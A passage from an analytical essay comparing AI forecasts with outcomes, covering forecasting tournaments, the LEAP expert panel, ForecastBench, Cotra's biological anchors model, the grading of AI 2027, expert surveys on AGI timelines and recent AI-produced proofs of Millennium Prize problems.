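| Olympiad gold | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Both groups underestimated routine progress, as measured by the benchmark scores. They underestimated the Olympiad gold, a milestone with no precedent, even more. Superforecasters gave the three benchmark results an average probability of 12%, about five times what they gave the gold medal. For experts the ratio was about three and a half. This fits the common view that breakthroughs are harder to predict, but the gold medal is only one milestone. Participants were forecasting the year of the first gold, so their error was about timing. Someone who gave 2.3% to a gold by 2025 could still have been almost certain of one by 2040.

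The four results reflect worse on the forecasters if the outcomes were independent than if they were connected. If they were independent, the superforecasters' probabilities imply that all four would happen about once in 32,000 cases, and the experts' probabilities imply about once in 500. But the outcomes were connected to some degree, because faster AI research raises every score at once. In the extreme case, where the less likely outcomes never happen without the more likely ones, the chance of all four equals the chance of the gold medal, which was 2.3% for the superforecasters and 8.6% for the experts. The superforecasters' record on AI could therefore be anything from a single piece of bad luck to overwhelming evidence of a faulty method.

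Forecasters erred in the same direction in an earlier contest, in which the AI researcher Jacob Steinhardt collected forecasts of scores on MATH and other benchmarks between 2021 and 2023. Sarma and colleagues recount that AI experts and superforecasters both underestimated the scores, which fell far into the upper tail of their forecast distributions. Steinhardt's own forecasts and Metaculus's pooled forecast were the best calibrated. By the second year, machine learning researchers had improved their calibration, but superforecasters still underestimated progress. The contest's second year gave forecasters a chance to improve that they would not have when forecasting the first accident of its kind.

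### Where forecasters expected too much

In the same tournament, participants overestimated progress in climate technology. The median superforecaster expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $4.50 a kilogram in 2024, and the median expert expected $3.50. It cost $7.50. For machines that remove carbon dioxide directly from the air, the two medians were 0.32 and 0.60 million tonnes a year, which were 32 and 60 times the true figure of 0.01 million.

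Costs and tonnages are ordinary measured quantities, and neither changed in an unprecedented way, so forecasters can be badly wrong about routine change over two years. These cases also count against correcting the AI errors by assuming that technology always moves faster than forecasters think, because that assumption would have made the climate forecasts worse.

In both fields, the experts expected more progress than the superforecasters, which made them more accurate on AI and less accurate on hydrogen and carbon capture. Across all the questions, superforecasters were about as accurate as experts answering within their own fields, and the gap between the best and worst groups of participants was only 0.18 standard deviations. So the experts may have been more accurate on AI because they were generally optimistic about their own subjects, and that optimism happened to be right for AI.

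### Why simple rules did so well

Individual participants did much better than a comparison group of educated members of the public, but they failed to beat two simple rules, "no change" and "the trend continues". Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, which was perhaps enough to beat "no change" but not "the trend continues".

According to the Forecasting Research Institute, a rule that ignores rare events scored so well because many of the questions concerned unlikely events that did not occur, and others concerned quantities that move slowly. The rule's score therefore does not establish that judgment adds nothing or that rare events are easy to predict.

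Suppose a tournament has ten questions about independent events that each have a 3% chance of happening. A perfectly calibrated forecaster forecasts 3% for each, while following the "no change" rule amounts to forecasting 0%. There is a 74% chance that none of the events happens, in which case the rule gets a perfect Brier score of 0 and the calibrated forecaster gets 0.0009. The rule does worse only if at least one event happens.

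The "no change" rule must have done badly on the AI benchmarks, where scores rose more than almost anyone expected. Its good overall result therefore came from the other questions. An average over all 38 questions mixes events that were easy to rule out with slow and fast trends, so it can't show whether rare developments are harder to predict than routine progress.

### From two years to a century

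The organisers also wanted to know whether accuracy on the short-range questions could show whose long-range forecasts to trust. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, the median expert gave a 20% chance of a global catastrophe by 2100 and a 6% chance of human extinction, while the median superforecaster gave 9% and 1%. The two groups differed most about AI. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, report that four months of discussion, with incentives to share the best arguments, hardly changed either group's forecasts.

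The correlations between participants' short-range accuracy and their estimates of long-range risks were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant. The most accurate quarter of participants did not differ notably from the rest in their views of the century's risks.

Short-range skill may still be useful over long periods, since nobody knows yet which long-range forecasts are right. The short questions may simply have been unable to separate the camps. One reader of the announcement quotes a finding that the participants most and least worried about AI agreed to a surprising extent on 45 shorter-run indicators. If two people give the same forecast for next year's benchmark scores and differ only about extinction, those scores can't be evidence for either view. So a good record on routine questions does not yet give a reason to prefer one estimate of catastrophic risk over another.

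More of the tournament's questions will have answers in 2030, and the organisers plan another comparison for 2050. One of the 2030 questions is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will by then affirm that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts 9%, so the evidence will favour the experts nine to one if he does, but the superforecasters by only 99 to 91 if he doesn't.

### A panel that answers every month

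The same institute began the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) in June 2025 to collect precise forecasts from the kind of expert policymakers consult. Its 339 experts include much-cited computer scientists, economists, technical staff at leading AI companies and policy researchers (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, 2025). Superforecasters and members of the public answer the same questions. For most quantities, participants give a median and the values they think the outcome has a 25% and a 75% chance of falling below. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Wave 2* (2025) lists 277 experts, 58 superforecasters and 1,022 members of the public for the August and September 2025 survey.

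Benjamin Todd, a writer on AI who sits on the panel, has compared some of its forecasts with what happened. In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026), he concludes that superforecasters and the public underestimated progress most, AI experts underestimated it less, and company leaders were slightly too optimistic. The table combines his figures with those in the panel's own reports.

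| Question | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, very hard mathematics problems | 75% by 2030 (median expert) | 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard), difficult programming problems | 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030 (median expert) | At least 33% soon after the survey |
| METR's time horizon at 80% reliability | 3 hours by the end of 2026 (most forecasters) | Reached in April 2026 |
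| Annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic together | $90 billion by the end of 2026 (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |

Todd's main figures are reasonably accurate. He puts the FrontierMath score at the end of 2025 at 40%, and a separate survey by Epoch AI and others used 40.7% to resolve the same question. The later score of 94% passed both the experts' median forecast for 2030 and the 90% that Murphy and colleagues treat as saturation. Only 23% of the experts had a median forecast that high.

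The figures for LiveCodeBench Pro agree less well. Todd gives a score of 53% for the end of 2025. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33%, which is now the lowest value at which the question could resolve. The set had only 15 problems, so 33% is five correct answers and 53% would be eight. At the time of the survey, the best models had each solved one. Both figures are far above the 14% that the median expert expected for 2026, but with so few problems, two or three lucky solutions can be mistaken for years of progress.

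On a less prominent question, Todd says that most forecasters expected AI to assist with 4% of work by the end of 2025 and that the true figure was 5.7%, another underestimate. However, Murphy and colleagues explain in the panel's own report that the organisers had shown participants a starting value of 2%, from an early version of a research paper. A later version put the starting value at about 4.1%. If the 5.7% belongs to the same series, AI use grew about 1.4-fold, while forecasters expected it to double. They would then have overestimated the growth, and underestimated the level only because the starting value they were shown was too low.

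Scoring forecasts before they are due also finds underestimates before overestimates. If a forecast says a benchmark will reach 75% by 2030, a score above 75% in 2026 already shows it was too low, but a forecast that is too high can fail only at the deadline. Todd notes that his own forecast of $225 billion in revenue for leading AI companies by the end of 2026 may turn out too high, but nobody can count that as a miss in October 2026. A list of early misses therefore exaggerates how one-sided the errors are, though this bias can't explain away the FrontierMath result, which came years ahead of the median forecast.

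### Why the panel was too slow

Todd gives two reasons for his own slow forecasts. He was unsure in early 2025 whether the faster growth since 2024 would last, so he often chose a rate between the old and new ones. He also thought about benchmark scores in percentage points, even though a rise from 2% to 4% can represent about as much progress as one from 10% to 20%.

FrontierMath shows how much the second mistake can matter. At the end of 2024, before OpenAI announced its o3 model, the best score was 2%. A year later it was 40.7%. Extending a straight line through these scores gives about 70% for September 2026. An S-shaped curve, which accounts for the point about small scores, gives about 90%, close to the actual 94%. But o3's announced score was 24%, and an S-shaped curve that starts there gives only about 55%. To get close to the actual score, a forecaster had to use an S-shaped curve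 and start it at 2% rather than 24%, though both starting scores were defensible.

The panel's members disagreed with one another, so the median forecast hides the minority who expected something close to what happened. Across the questions that let people express uncertainty, Murphy and colleagues attribute 51% of the total variation to disagreement between forecasters and 49% to each forecaster's own uncertainty. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and superforecasters update their AI timelines* reports that participants also changed their minds. In the survey of April and May 2026, experts and superforecasters expected more impact from AI than they had nine months earlier.

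All four questions in the table concern routine progress. The panel's broadest question is much harder to score, because no benchmark measures overall AI progress. Participants forecast whether the average panelist in 2030 will say the world is in a slow, moderate or rapid scenario, so they are predicting other people's opinions. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP* and the accompanying report at first misdescribed this question's results, and the institute revised both after readers pointed out the error.

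### Trends and thresholds in the same survey

No study seems to have compared how accurately the same people forecast rare and routine AI developments over the same time horizon, with enough questions of each kind. The nearest substitute is a survey by the website AI Digest, in which 421 people forecast AI progress in 2025. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* analyses the results. The respondents were mostly early in their careers, and half expected machines to outperform humans at every task by 2030, so they were not typical of AI researchers.

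They forecast scores on five benchmarks, the revenue of three AI companies and the share of Americans who would name technology as the country's most important problem. The last column below shows the median forecast's error as a percentage of the error from assuming no change. A perfect forecast scores 0%, and anything above 100% is worse than assuming no change.

| Question | Start | Median forecast | Outcome | Share of "no change" error |
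|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | 24% | 40% | 40.7% | 4% |
| RE-Bench (machine learning research) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 | 6% |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | 26% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity contests) | 35% | 62% | 82% | 43% |
| SWE-bench Verified (software repairs) | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% | 77% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion | 56% |
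| Americans naming technology as the top problem | 0.45% | 2% | 0.625% | 786% |

On benchmarks, the median forecast was much better than assuming no change, with an average of 31% in the last column. These respondents' forecast for FrontierMath at the end of 2025 was almost exactly right. Later that year, Todd forecast 32% for the end of 2026, which was lower than these respondents' forecast for the end of 2025 but still more optimistic than most of the LEAP panel. Since both groups were forecasting the same benchmark, the choice of forecasters mattered at least as much as the subject of the question.

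Revenue was also a routine quantity, yet the median forecast was too low by almost half. Part of the error came from the starting value, which included an old figure for OpenAI. Epoch AI estimates that the correct total at the end of 2024 was about $6.4 billion. Many respondents also expected the companies' revenue to double or triple in a year, but it grew about 4.8-fold. In contrast, forecasters expected public concern to spread much faster than it did.

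Survey respondents also gave probabilities for four events. At the time, OpenAI rated its models' dangerous capabilities as low, medium, high or critical in each of four areas, and each event was a rise in one of those ratings during the year. The median probability was 60% for cybersecurity, 65% for a model's ability to act autonomously and 30% for help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. All three ratings rose. The fourth area was persuasion, which OpenAI removed from the scheme in April, so that forecast could not be scored.

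The Brier score for the three events is 0.26, slightly worse than answering "50%" to each. On the table's measure, someone certain that no rating would change would have an error of 100%. The median forecast had an error of 48% for the events and 31% for benchmarks. So the events look somewhat harder to predict than the benchmark scores, and about as hard as revenue.

This is weak evidence for the common view because it rests on three events, all of which depended on the same models and the same company's decisions. A change in a rating is also not a major accident or a breakthrough. On the weapons question, people who imagined only one route to the event gave it too low a probability, a difficulty that may be more typical of unusual events. Respondents doubted that models could invent new kinds of threat, and Epoch AI thinks they were right. But the rating could also rise if models gave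 enough help to people with basic training, and GPT-5.2 seems to have met that condition.

### How many questions a record needs

Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022), in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, say that forecasters of such risks get accuracy feedback only slowly. The arithmetic shows how slowly. Suppose a forecaster gives many events a 1% chance, and a sceptic suspects that such events really happen 2% of the time. The number of independent questions needed to tell is roughly

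n = [z_α √(p₀(1 − p₀)) + z_β √(p₁(1 − p₁))]² / (p₁ − p₀)²

where p₀ is the rate the forecaster claims and p₁ the rate the sceptic suspects. The value z_α = 1.645 limits the chance of wrongly rejecting a correct forecaster to 5%. The value z_β = 0.842 gives an 80% chance of catching one whose events happen at the rate p₁. With rates of 1% and 2%,

n = (1.645 × 0.0995 + 0.842 × 0.14)² / 0.01² ≈ 793

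or roughly 800 questions. About eight of the events should happen if the forecaster is right and about sixteen if the sceptic is. The formula treats these counts as if they followed a normal curve, and an exact calculation needs somewhat more questions.

The same test needs about 15 questions to detect that a forecaster is wrong by a factor of two when the rates are 30% and 60%, about 70 when they are 10% and 20%, and about 8,000 when they are 0.1% and 0.2%. Comparing two forecasters' Brier scores takes even more questions than testing one forecaster's calibration, as the earlier figure of nearly 2,000 questions at 1% showed.

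A tournament that asked twenty such questions about AI every year would need forty years to reach 800. By then, both the forecasters and the technology would have changed. The questions would also have to be independent, and AI questions rarely are. If every pair of outcomes in a given period has a correlation of just 0.01, 800 questions provide as much information about the underlying rate as 89 independent ones. Adding more questions from the same period cannot raise that equivalent above 100 independent questions. Organisers can exceed this limit only by waiting for new periods or asking about unrelated subjects.

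People also have trouble stating small probabilities consistently. One reader of the tournament's announcement pointed to a survey of the public in which estimates of extinction risk were about a million times lower when people answered in odds, such as "1 in 10,000", than when they answered in percentages. An employee of the institute replied that its researchers were surprised by the size of the effect but expected a smaller one among tournament participants, who had more practice with probabilities or had already thought about the risks. Nobody had tested that, and a scoring rule cannot correct for answers that depend so heavily on the format.

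### AI systems as forecasters

AI systems can answer thousands of questions cheaply, which removes one of the limits on human tournaments. On general subjects, they now forecast about as well as the best human forecasters. In September 2026, an AI won the seasonal Metaculus Cup for the first time, and other AI systems took second and fifth place (*Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*, Hindustan Times).

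ForecastBench, a continuing test of AI forecasters, can be used to roughly compare routine and one-off questions, though not about AI in particular. Its "dataset" questions ask about regular series such as economic statistics and share prices. Its "market" questions come from forecasting platforms and often concern single events without close precedents. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reports that AI systems matched superforecasters on the dataset questions in May 2026. By July, only about two months later, one system ranked above them on the market questions too.

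The comparison with humans is imprecise, because superforecasters last answered ForecastBench questions in 2024 and the institute estimates how they would do now. Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn't Measure (Yet)* adds that the questions answered so far are mostly those with the shortest horizons. Good Judgment has an interest in the result, since it runs the platform that supplies many superforecasters, but the objection is sound because predicting a one-off event next month is very different from predicting a transformative system next decade.

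AI forecasters' success does not seem to extend to predicting AI progress. The Astral Codex Ten post *The AI Forecasting Agenda* calls AI progress a "forecasting anomaly" that the best human and AI forecasters have underestimated every year. In the summer of 2026, for instance, they gave a 5% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize Problem that year. In September, OpenAI announced a solution to one, which mathematicians have not yet validated.

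The post offers two explanations. One is that AI capabilities rise together, so the misses from 2022 to 2026 amount to a single large error that may not recur. The other is that good forecasters usually start from a historical rate and adjust it slightly, which works badly for AI, and that people who reason from a big idea such as scaling laws do better. The 2025 survey gives the second explanation limited support, because respondents immersed in AI forecast benchmarks well. But among them, those who expected human-level machines by 2030 were no more accurate than those who expected them later.

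### Forecasting scientific advances

Breakthroughs in other sciences provide a larger sample. In *Scientific reasoning does not reliably translate into scientific forecasting in frontier AI*, Wu, Lu and colleagues (2026) used 4,760 scientific results published between January 2024 and March 2026 to test six AI models on whether an advance would happen, by what method and when. One result, published in December 2025, was that certain drugs strengthened the pain relief from morphine and fentanyl in mice without worsening the opioids' effects on breathing and the heart. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 predicted that nobody would show this by the end of 2025, and gave November 2029 as the date.

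Every model was close to the 50% accuracy of a coin toss when predicting whether an advance would happen. GPT-5.4 was right 49.1% of the time about results published after its training data ended, and did only 1.2 percentage points better on earlier results, which it might have read about. The "no" questions were altered versions of real findings, often different in one technical detail, so a model could fail them without being a poor forecaster. Near-chance accuracy on both earlier and later results suggests that the questions tested something in addition to foresight, perhaps memory for detail.

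The models did much better at choosing the method from a list, mostly because the right method was already on it. GPT-5.4 picked the right one of four options 79.2% of the time. When the models had to propose a method themselves, even GPT-5.4 scored only 3.3 out of 10 for how closely its proposal matched what the scientists had done. Its proposals were often feasible but different from the method that succeeded. The multiple-choice score therefore doesn't necessarily contradict the idea that the form of a development is harder to predict than whether it will happen.

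The predicted dates were too late for every model, by 9.5 months on average for GPT-5.4 and by about three years for the older GPT-4o. Giving models more information from before the cutoff improved their forecasts but did not remove the errors. Some of this lateness may come from how Wu and colleagues chose the events, because advances that took longer than expected, or never happened, could not enter the sample. If an advance is equally likely to arrive at any time in the next ten years, a sensible forecaster's median is five years away. A test that includes only advances published within two years will make that forecaster look about four years too late on average.

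## Surveys, models and scenarios of transformative AI

Transformative AI has not arrived, so nobody can yet score forecasts of when it will. But the forecasts have changed over time, and most of them rest on smaller claims about computing power, benchmark scores or mathematical problems, which people can already check.

### What AI researchers expect

AI Impacts, the group that counted technological jumps, has asked AI researchers nearly the same questions several times since 2016. Its main question is about high-level machine intelligence, which it defines as the point when unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) describes the October 2023 round, which covered 2,778 researchers. Müller and Bostrom's *Future progress in artificial intelligence* (2025) gives the results of a survey they ran in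 2012 and 2013.

| Survey | Year by which the typical respondent saw a 50% chance |
|---|---|
| Müller and Bostrom, 2012–13 | 2040–2050 |
| AI Impacts, 2016 | 2061 |
| AI Impacts, 2022 | 2060 |
| AI Impacts, 2023 | 2047 |

The later date in 2016 is probably partly due to a different question. Müller and Bostrom asked about a machine that could do most human professions at least as well as a typical person, which is easier than beating people at everything. The move from 2060 to 2047 is harder to explain by wording, because the questions were almost identical. Those two rounds took place about a year apart, one before ChatGPT's release and one after.

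The 13-year shift in the median forecast looks smaller as a yearly probability. If the chance of arrival is the same every year, a median 38 years away implies about 1.8% a year, and a median 24 years away implies 2.8%. An increase of one percentage point in the yearly chance is not an excessive response to the release of ChatGPT.

The 2023 answers fit a constant yearly chance surprisingly well. Respondents gave high-level machine intelligence a 10% chance by 2027, and a constant 2.8% a year implies 11%. They gave a 10% chance that machines would be able to fully automate every occupation by 2037 and a 50% chance by 2116, and both answers fit a chance of about 0.7% a year. Someone who expects a constant yearly chance has a view on how likely the event is but no reason to favour one year over another. But two points are weak evidence for a constant chance, and individual respondents may hold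 much firmer views about timing that the combined answer hides.

Sarma and colleagues warn that surveys may attract researchers who are optimistic about their field, and that rewording a question substantially changes the answers. The two questions above are an extreme example. Their forecast dates are 69 years apart, even though a machine that outperforms people at every task could presumably do every job, since jobs consist of tasks.

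### A mathematical problem that fell early

AI Impacts surveyed researchers again in December 2024 and published the results in September 2026. The median respondent expected AI to solve a long-standing unsolved mathematical problem by about 2054. The question concerned problems of the kind for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offers its $1 million Millennium Prizes.

In the month the results appeared, OpenAI announced that it had a solution to one of the seven. The problem is whether the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move, allow a fluid that starts out moving smoothly to reach infinite speed in a finite time. According to OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), a group of about 10,000 AI agents running on an unreleased model took about 88 hours to find a case in which this happens. In that case, a smooth outside force acts on a fluid at rest,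 which the official statement of the problem allows. GPT-6 Astra then spent 17 hours translating the proof into Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check that each step follows from the ones before.

Mathematicians initially responded with some caution. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026) treated the problem as solved, though "not without controversy". The European Mathematical Society's *EMS statement on Navier–Stokes announcement* (2026), published two days later, said that the problem "may finally have been resolved".

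In October, Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, compared the written proof with the Lean code and found that they do not match. In one lemma, for example, the written proof needs four additional derivatives of a function to control the result, while the Lean code needs five. The Lean check therefore doesn't show that the written argument is right. However, Bastounis and colleagues accept that the code establishes the theorem, and they do not claim that the written proof is wrong. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* reports that Hansen thinks the code reflects a real solution, and that OpenAI says its models may have produced two distinct proofs.

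The Clay institute has not accepted the solution. Hindustan Times' *Prime-number puzzle & fluid equations* quotes the institute's 11 September statement that the problem had "apparently been settled" and that its review would be "deliberately unhurried". Under the institute's rules, a solution must be in print for at least two years and win general acceptance before the institute will consider it. OpenAI says it does not intend to claim the prize. By late November 2026, the theorem was very probably proved, but the written argument still needed ordinary peer review.

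A second result has firmer outside support. On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about how prime numbers are distributed. He said he had found it while working with the company's model Claude. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean code, and no person has yet read the whole argument. Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certifies it as correct. By the next day, dozens of people had compiled the code, two independent tools had confirmed that it proves the intended statement, and several separate programs had checked the logic.

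The survey's median was therefore about 28 years too late, unless AI is required to work without human help. If the yearly chance is constant, a median of 2054 still implies about a 4% chance by September 2026, close to the 5% that the best forecasters gave that summer for a solution within the year. Sarma and colleagues report that a quarter of the experts on the Forecasting Research Institute's panel gave AI an 81% chance of solving a Millennium problem by 2040, while another quarter gave 30%. At a constant yearly chance, even 81% over 15 years amounts to about 10% a year.

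This is a clear example of a breakthrough whose timing forecasters failed to predict, though the successes came so close together that mistiming them probably counts as one error.

Experts may still be able to judge which problems are within reach. In October, OpenAI announced a proof of half of another Millennium problem, which asks whether Yang–Mills theory, the basis of much of particle physics, is mathematically sound. Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy* reports that in November five outside physicists said they were satisfied with the proof. The physicist Edward Witten said that it built on techniques from the 1980s with "no obvious showstoppers", and that more people working on them could have completed the proof by the 1990s. He knows of no such starting point for the other half of the problem and guesses that a solution is "pretty far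 off". If AI solves that half soon, expert knowledge of the obstacles will look much less useful for forecasting.

### The biological anchors model

In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at Open Philanthropy, wrote a report on biological anchors that estimated when transformative AI might arrive. She based the estimate on how much computing it would take to train such a system and when developers could afford that much, rather than on asking people for a year.

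The largest training run in 2020, for GPT-3, took about 10²³ operations. To estimate the compute available for later training runs, Cotra projected how much companies' spending would grow and how many operations each dollar would buy. She also projected algorithmic progress, the gain in efficiency from better software. Multiplying computing power by this gain gives "effective compute".

Nobody knew how much computation a transformative system would need, so Cotra based several estimates on biology. A low one was the computation a human brain performs from birth to adulthood, roughly 10²⁴ operations. The highest, about 10⁴¹, was all the computation nervous systems performed during evolution. Others used the brain's size to estimate the computation needed to train a neural network of similar power. She weighted the estimates by how plausible she found them.

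The forecast is the year in which available compute reaches the compute required. Both are uncertain, so the result is a spread of dates, with a median in the early 2050s.

Scott Alexander's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (Astral Codex Ten) argues that the model's assumptions have held up better than its predicted date for transformative AI. Progress since 2020 came largely from more computing, as Cotra expected and many critics did not. She was also close on spending and the price of computing, so she more or less foresaw the data-centre boom. But Alexander thinks a date in the 2050s is no longer plausible, and Cotra moved her median to 2040 in 2022.

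The main error Alexander identifies is in algorithmic progress. Cotra assumed that efficiency grows about 30% a year, while Epoch AI later estimated 200%, which means it triples each year. Over five years, efficiency grows 3.7-fold at 30% and 243-fold at 200%, so the forecast is too low by a factor of 65.

Cotra's figure came mainly from a study of six image-recognition models, in which the computing needed to match AlexNet halved every 16 months, an efficiency gain of 68% a year. She lowered this to 30% because researchers can work directly on a narrow benchmark, whereas nobody could yet measure progress towards a transformative system. On a logarithmic scale, her adjustment accounts for about three-tenths of the gap between 30% and 200%. Alexander attributes the error to the choice of task, because matching AlexNet was already easy and efficiency improves much faster on hard tasks, which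 have more room for improvement.

Cotra wrote at the time that she had done very little research on algorithmic progress and had spent less time on it than on any other main part of the model. She treated steady algorithmic progress separately from breakthroughs that might suddenly make a transformative system feasible. If Alexander is right, her forecast of a rare event went wrong because she misjudged the steady progress, a routine quantity that somebody could have measured better.

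The evidence for the rest of the model is uneven. Spending and chip prices are documented. The claim that the anchors were about right is based on Alexander's impression of how far AI has come and still has to go. Even the corrected rate of algorithmic progress is uncertain, because estimates of it vary widely.

### How two growth rates move a date by decades

The arrival date in a model of this kind is

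year = 2020 + log₁₀(R/10²³) / log₁₀(g × a)

where R is the effective compute required, g the yearly growth in computing and a the yearly gain from algorithms. Suppose R is 10³⁵, a figure chosen only for illustration. Epoch AI's estimates are g = 3.6 and a = 3.0. The table compares them with a forecaster who expects computing to double each year and algorithms to improve by 30%.

| | Algorithms improve 1.3 times a year | Algorithms improve 3.0 times a year |
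|---|---|---|
| Computing grows 2.0 times a year | 2049 | 2035 |
| Computing grows 3.6 times a year | 2038 | 2032 |

Neither error exceeds a factor of 2.4 in a single year, but together they move the date by 17 years. None of the four cases involves a breakthrough or sudden jump.

When growth is slower, every other mistake also shifts the date further. If the requirement turns out to be a thousand times higher, the date is about three years later at the fastest combined rate and seven years later at the slowest. Cotra's lowest and highest anchors are 17 powers of ten apart, a gap that takes 16 years to cross at the fastest rate and 41 at the slowest. Growth rates will also not stay constant, because companies cannot multiply their spending indefinitely, so the true uncertainty is wider than the table shows.

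### Grading AI 2027

*AI 2027*, a scenario that the AI Futures Project published in April 2025, describes the development of superintelligence almost month by month. In it, AI systems take over all coding early in 2027 and improve themselves to far beyond human ability by the end of the year. A scenario this specific is almost certainly wrong in places, but its detail makes the early parts easy to check.

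In February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the AI 2027 scenario, compared its predictions for 2025 with what happened. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) expresses each comparison as a pace of progress, where 100% means that reality kept up with the scenario and 50% means that it moved half as fast. Combining the categories of quantitative predictions, they put the overall pace at roughly 65%. They later added a preliminary estimate of about 75%, based on data up to July 2026.

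The accuracy of individual predictions varied considerably. OpenAI's annualised revenue reached about $20 billion, slightly above the predicted $18 billion. Its valuation reached $500 billion in October 2025, whereas the scenario predicted that companies would pass that mark in June. The scenario also predicted that the best score on the software benchmark SWE-bench Verified would rise from 72% to 85% by the middle of 2025, but the best model managed only 74.5%. The authors judged most of their qualitative predictions to be on pace, including that AI agents would impress people in demonstrations but remain unreliable in practice.

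The overall grade depends on how the forecasters combine the results. Different averages across categories range from 58% to 66%. Averaging over individual predictions gives 75%, and the median prediction gives 84%, though the forecasters consider both less informative. Progress on METR's time horizons was at 66% of the pace on their originally published graph, which contained an error, but 104% of the pace in a central run of their model. They also had to guess some outcomes, such as the size of the largest training runs, which companies keep secret.

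At 65% of the scenario's speed, the year of runaway improvement would stretch from late 2027 to mid-2029. At 75%, it would stretch from August 2027 to the end of 2028. However, Lifland and Kokotajlo expect growth in computing and in the number of human researchers to slow, so their adjusted estimate, based on the 65% figure, was mid-2028 to mid-2030.

The authors graded their own predictions, but they published each prediction and outcome, so others can dispute the grades. Progress at 65% to 75% of the predicted pace is a respectable result for such a bold forecast. The forecast overestimated progress, while most forecasters underestimated progress on benchmarks.

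But the grade covers only the early part of the scenario, when progress is still ordinary. The later, dramatic part depends on AI systems greatly speeding up AI research, and that speedup was smaller than predicted. The original estimate of how much AI was already helping researchers in early 2025 was too high, so the revised estimate for the end of the year was close to the original one for its beginning. Accurate revenue predictions are therefore weak evidence that superintelligence would follow within a year of automated coding.

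### Current dates and what they refer to

The Forecasting Research Institute's panel most recently forecast when AGI would arrive in the survey of April and May 2026. The survey uses a demanding definition, under which AI must outperform a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. Metaculus, a website that pools its users' forecasts, has two questions with more specific tests. A "weakly general" system must pass a short conversation test, interpret ambiguous sentences, do well in school mathematics and play an old video game. A "general" system must also pass a two-hour test with expert judges and assemble a model car from instructions.

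| Forecaster | Event | Median date |
|---|---|---|
| Metaculus, July 2026 | "Weakly general" AI | 2028 |
| Kokotajlo, February 2026 | AI fully automates coding | 2029 |
| Lifland, February 2026 | AI fully automates coding | Early 2030s |
| Metaculus, July 2026 | First general AI system | 2032 |
| AI Impacts' respondents, 2023 | Machines better and cheaper at every task | 2047 |
| Forecasting Research Institute's experts, 2026 | AGI, if it arrives before 2100 | 2050 |
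| AI Impacts' respondents, 2023 | Machines able to fully automate every occupation | 2116 |

The panel's median date of 2050 assumes that most panelists will agree before 2100 that AGI exists. The median expert gave that an 80% chance. Someone who gave both median answers would put the chance of AGI by 2050 at about 40%, so their unconditional median would be later. Quoting 2050 without the condition makes the panel sound more confident than it is.

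Some of the spread comes from definitions. Metaculus's users give dates four years apart for two kinds of "general" AI, and AI Impacts' respondents give dates 69 years apart for two descriptions of machines that can replace human labour. Each pair of dates comes from the same group of people, so the gaps don't reflect disagreement between groups about the facts. The 69-year gap is too large for the definitions alone to justify, which suggests that many respondents had no settled view.

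Forecasts also differ when the definition is the same. Kokotajlo and Lifland use the same model, but their median dates for automated coding are a few years apart. Kokotajlo expects superintelligence about one year after automated coding, and Lifland expects it about two years after.

Lifland's view therefore implies superintelligence by roughly the mid-2030s, which would easily meet the panel's definition of AGI. The panel's experts expect AGI about fifteen years later, and this gap would remain even if both used the same definition. It depends largely on whether automating AI research would quickly lead to all the other capabilities, or whether the need for experiments, computing power and training on tasks that are hard to grade would still slow progress. AI's help to researchers came more slowly than expected in 2025, which counts somewhat against the fast view but does not settle what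 happens once AI can do the research itself.

Large effects could also come well before AGI. Sarma and colleagues report that the panel's median expert expected AI to be comparable to a "technology of the century" by 2040, ten years before the panel's date for AGI.

### Do moving dates show that forecasting has failed?

Forecasters who never changed their dates would be ignoring evidence, so a better test of their forecasts is whether the changes were predictable. A forecaster who expects to raise a probability next year already has a reason to raise it now. A long run of revisions in one direction therefore suggests that forecasters are responding too slowly to evidence.

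Between 2020 and 2023, the forecasts mostly moved earlier. Cotra moved from the 2050s to 2040, and the surveyed researchers moved from 2060 to 2047. In 2023, Tom Davidson updated Cotra's model to account for AI systems speeding up AI research, which brought its median forward from 2053 to 2043. But Davidson's change came from a new assumption, and the other two revisions both followed the surprising success of language models, so the three are closer to one surprise than to three separate ones. The forecasts behind *AI 2027* later moved in the other direction, because progress was slower than in the scenario. This looks more like ordinary learning than like forecasters repeating the same mistake, although the record is too short to be sure.

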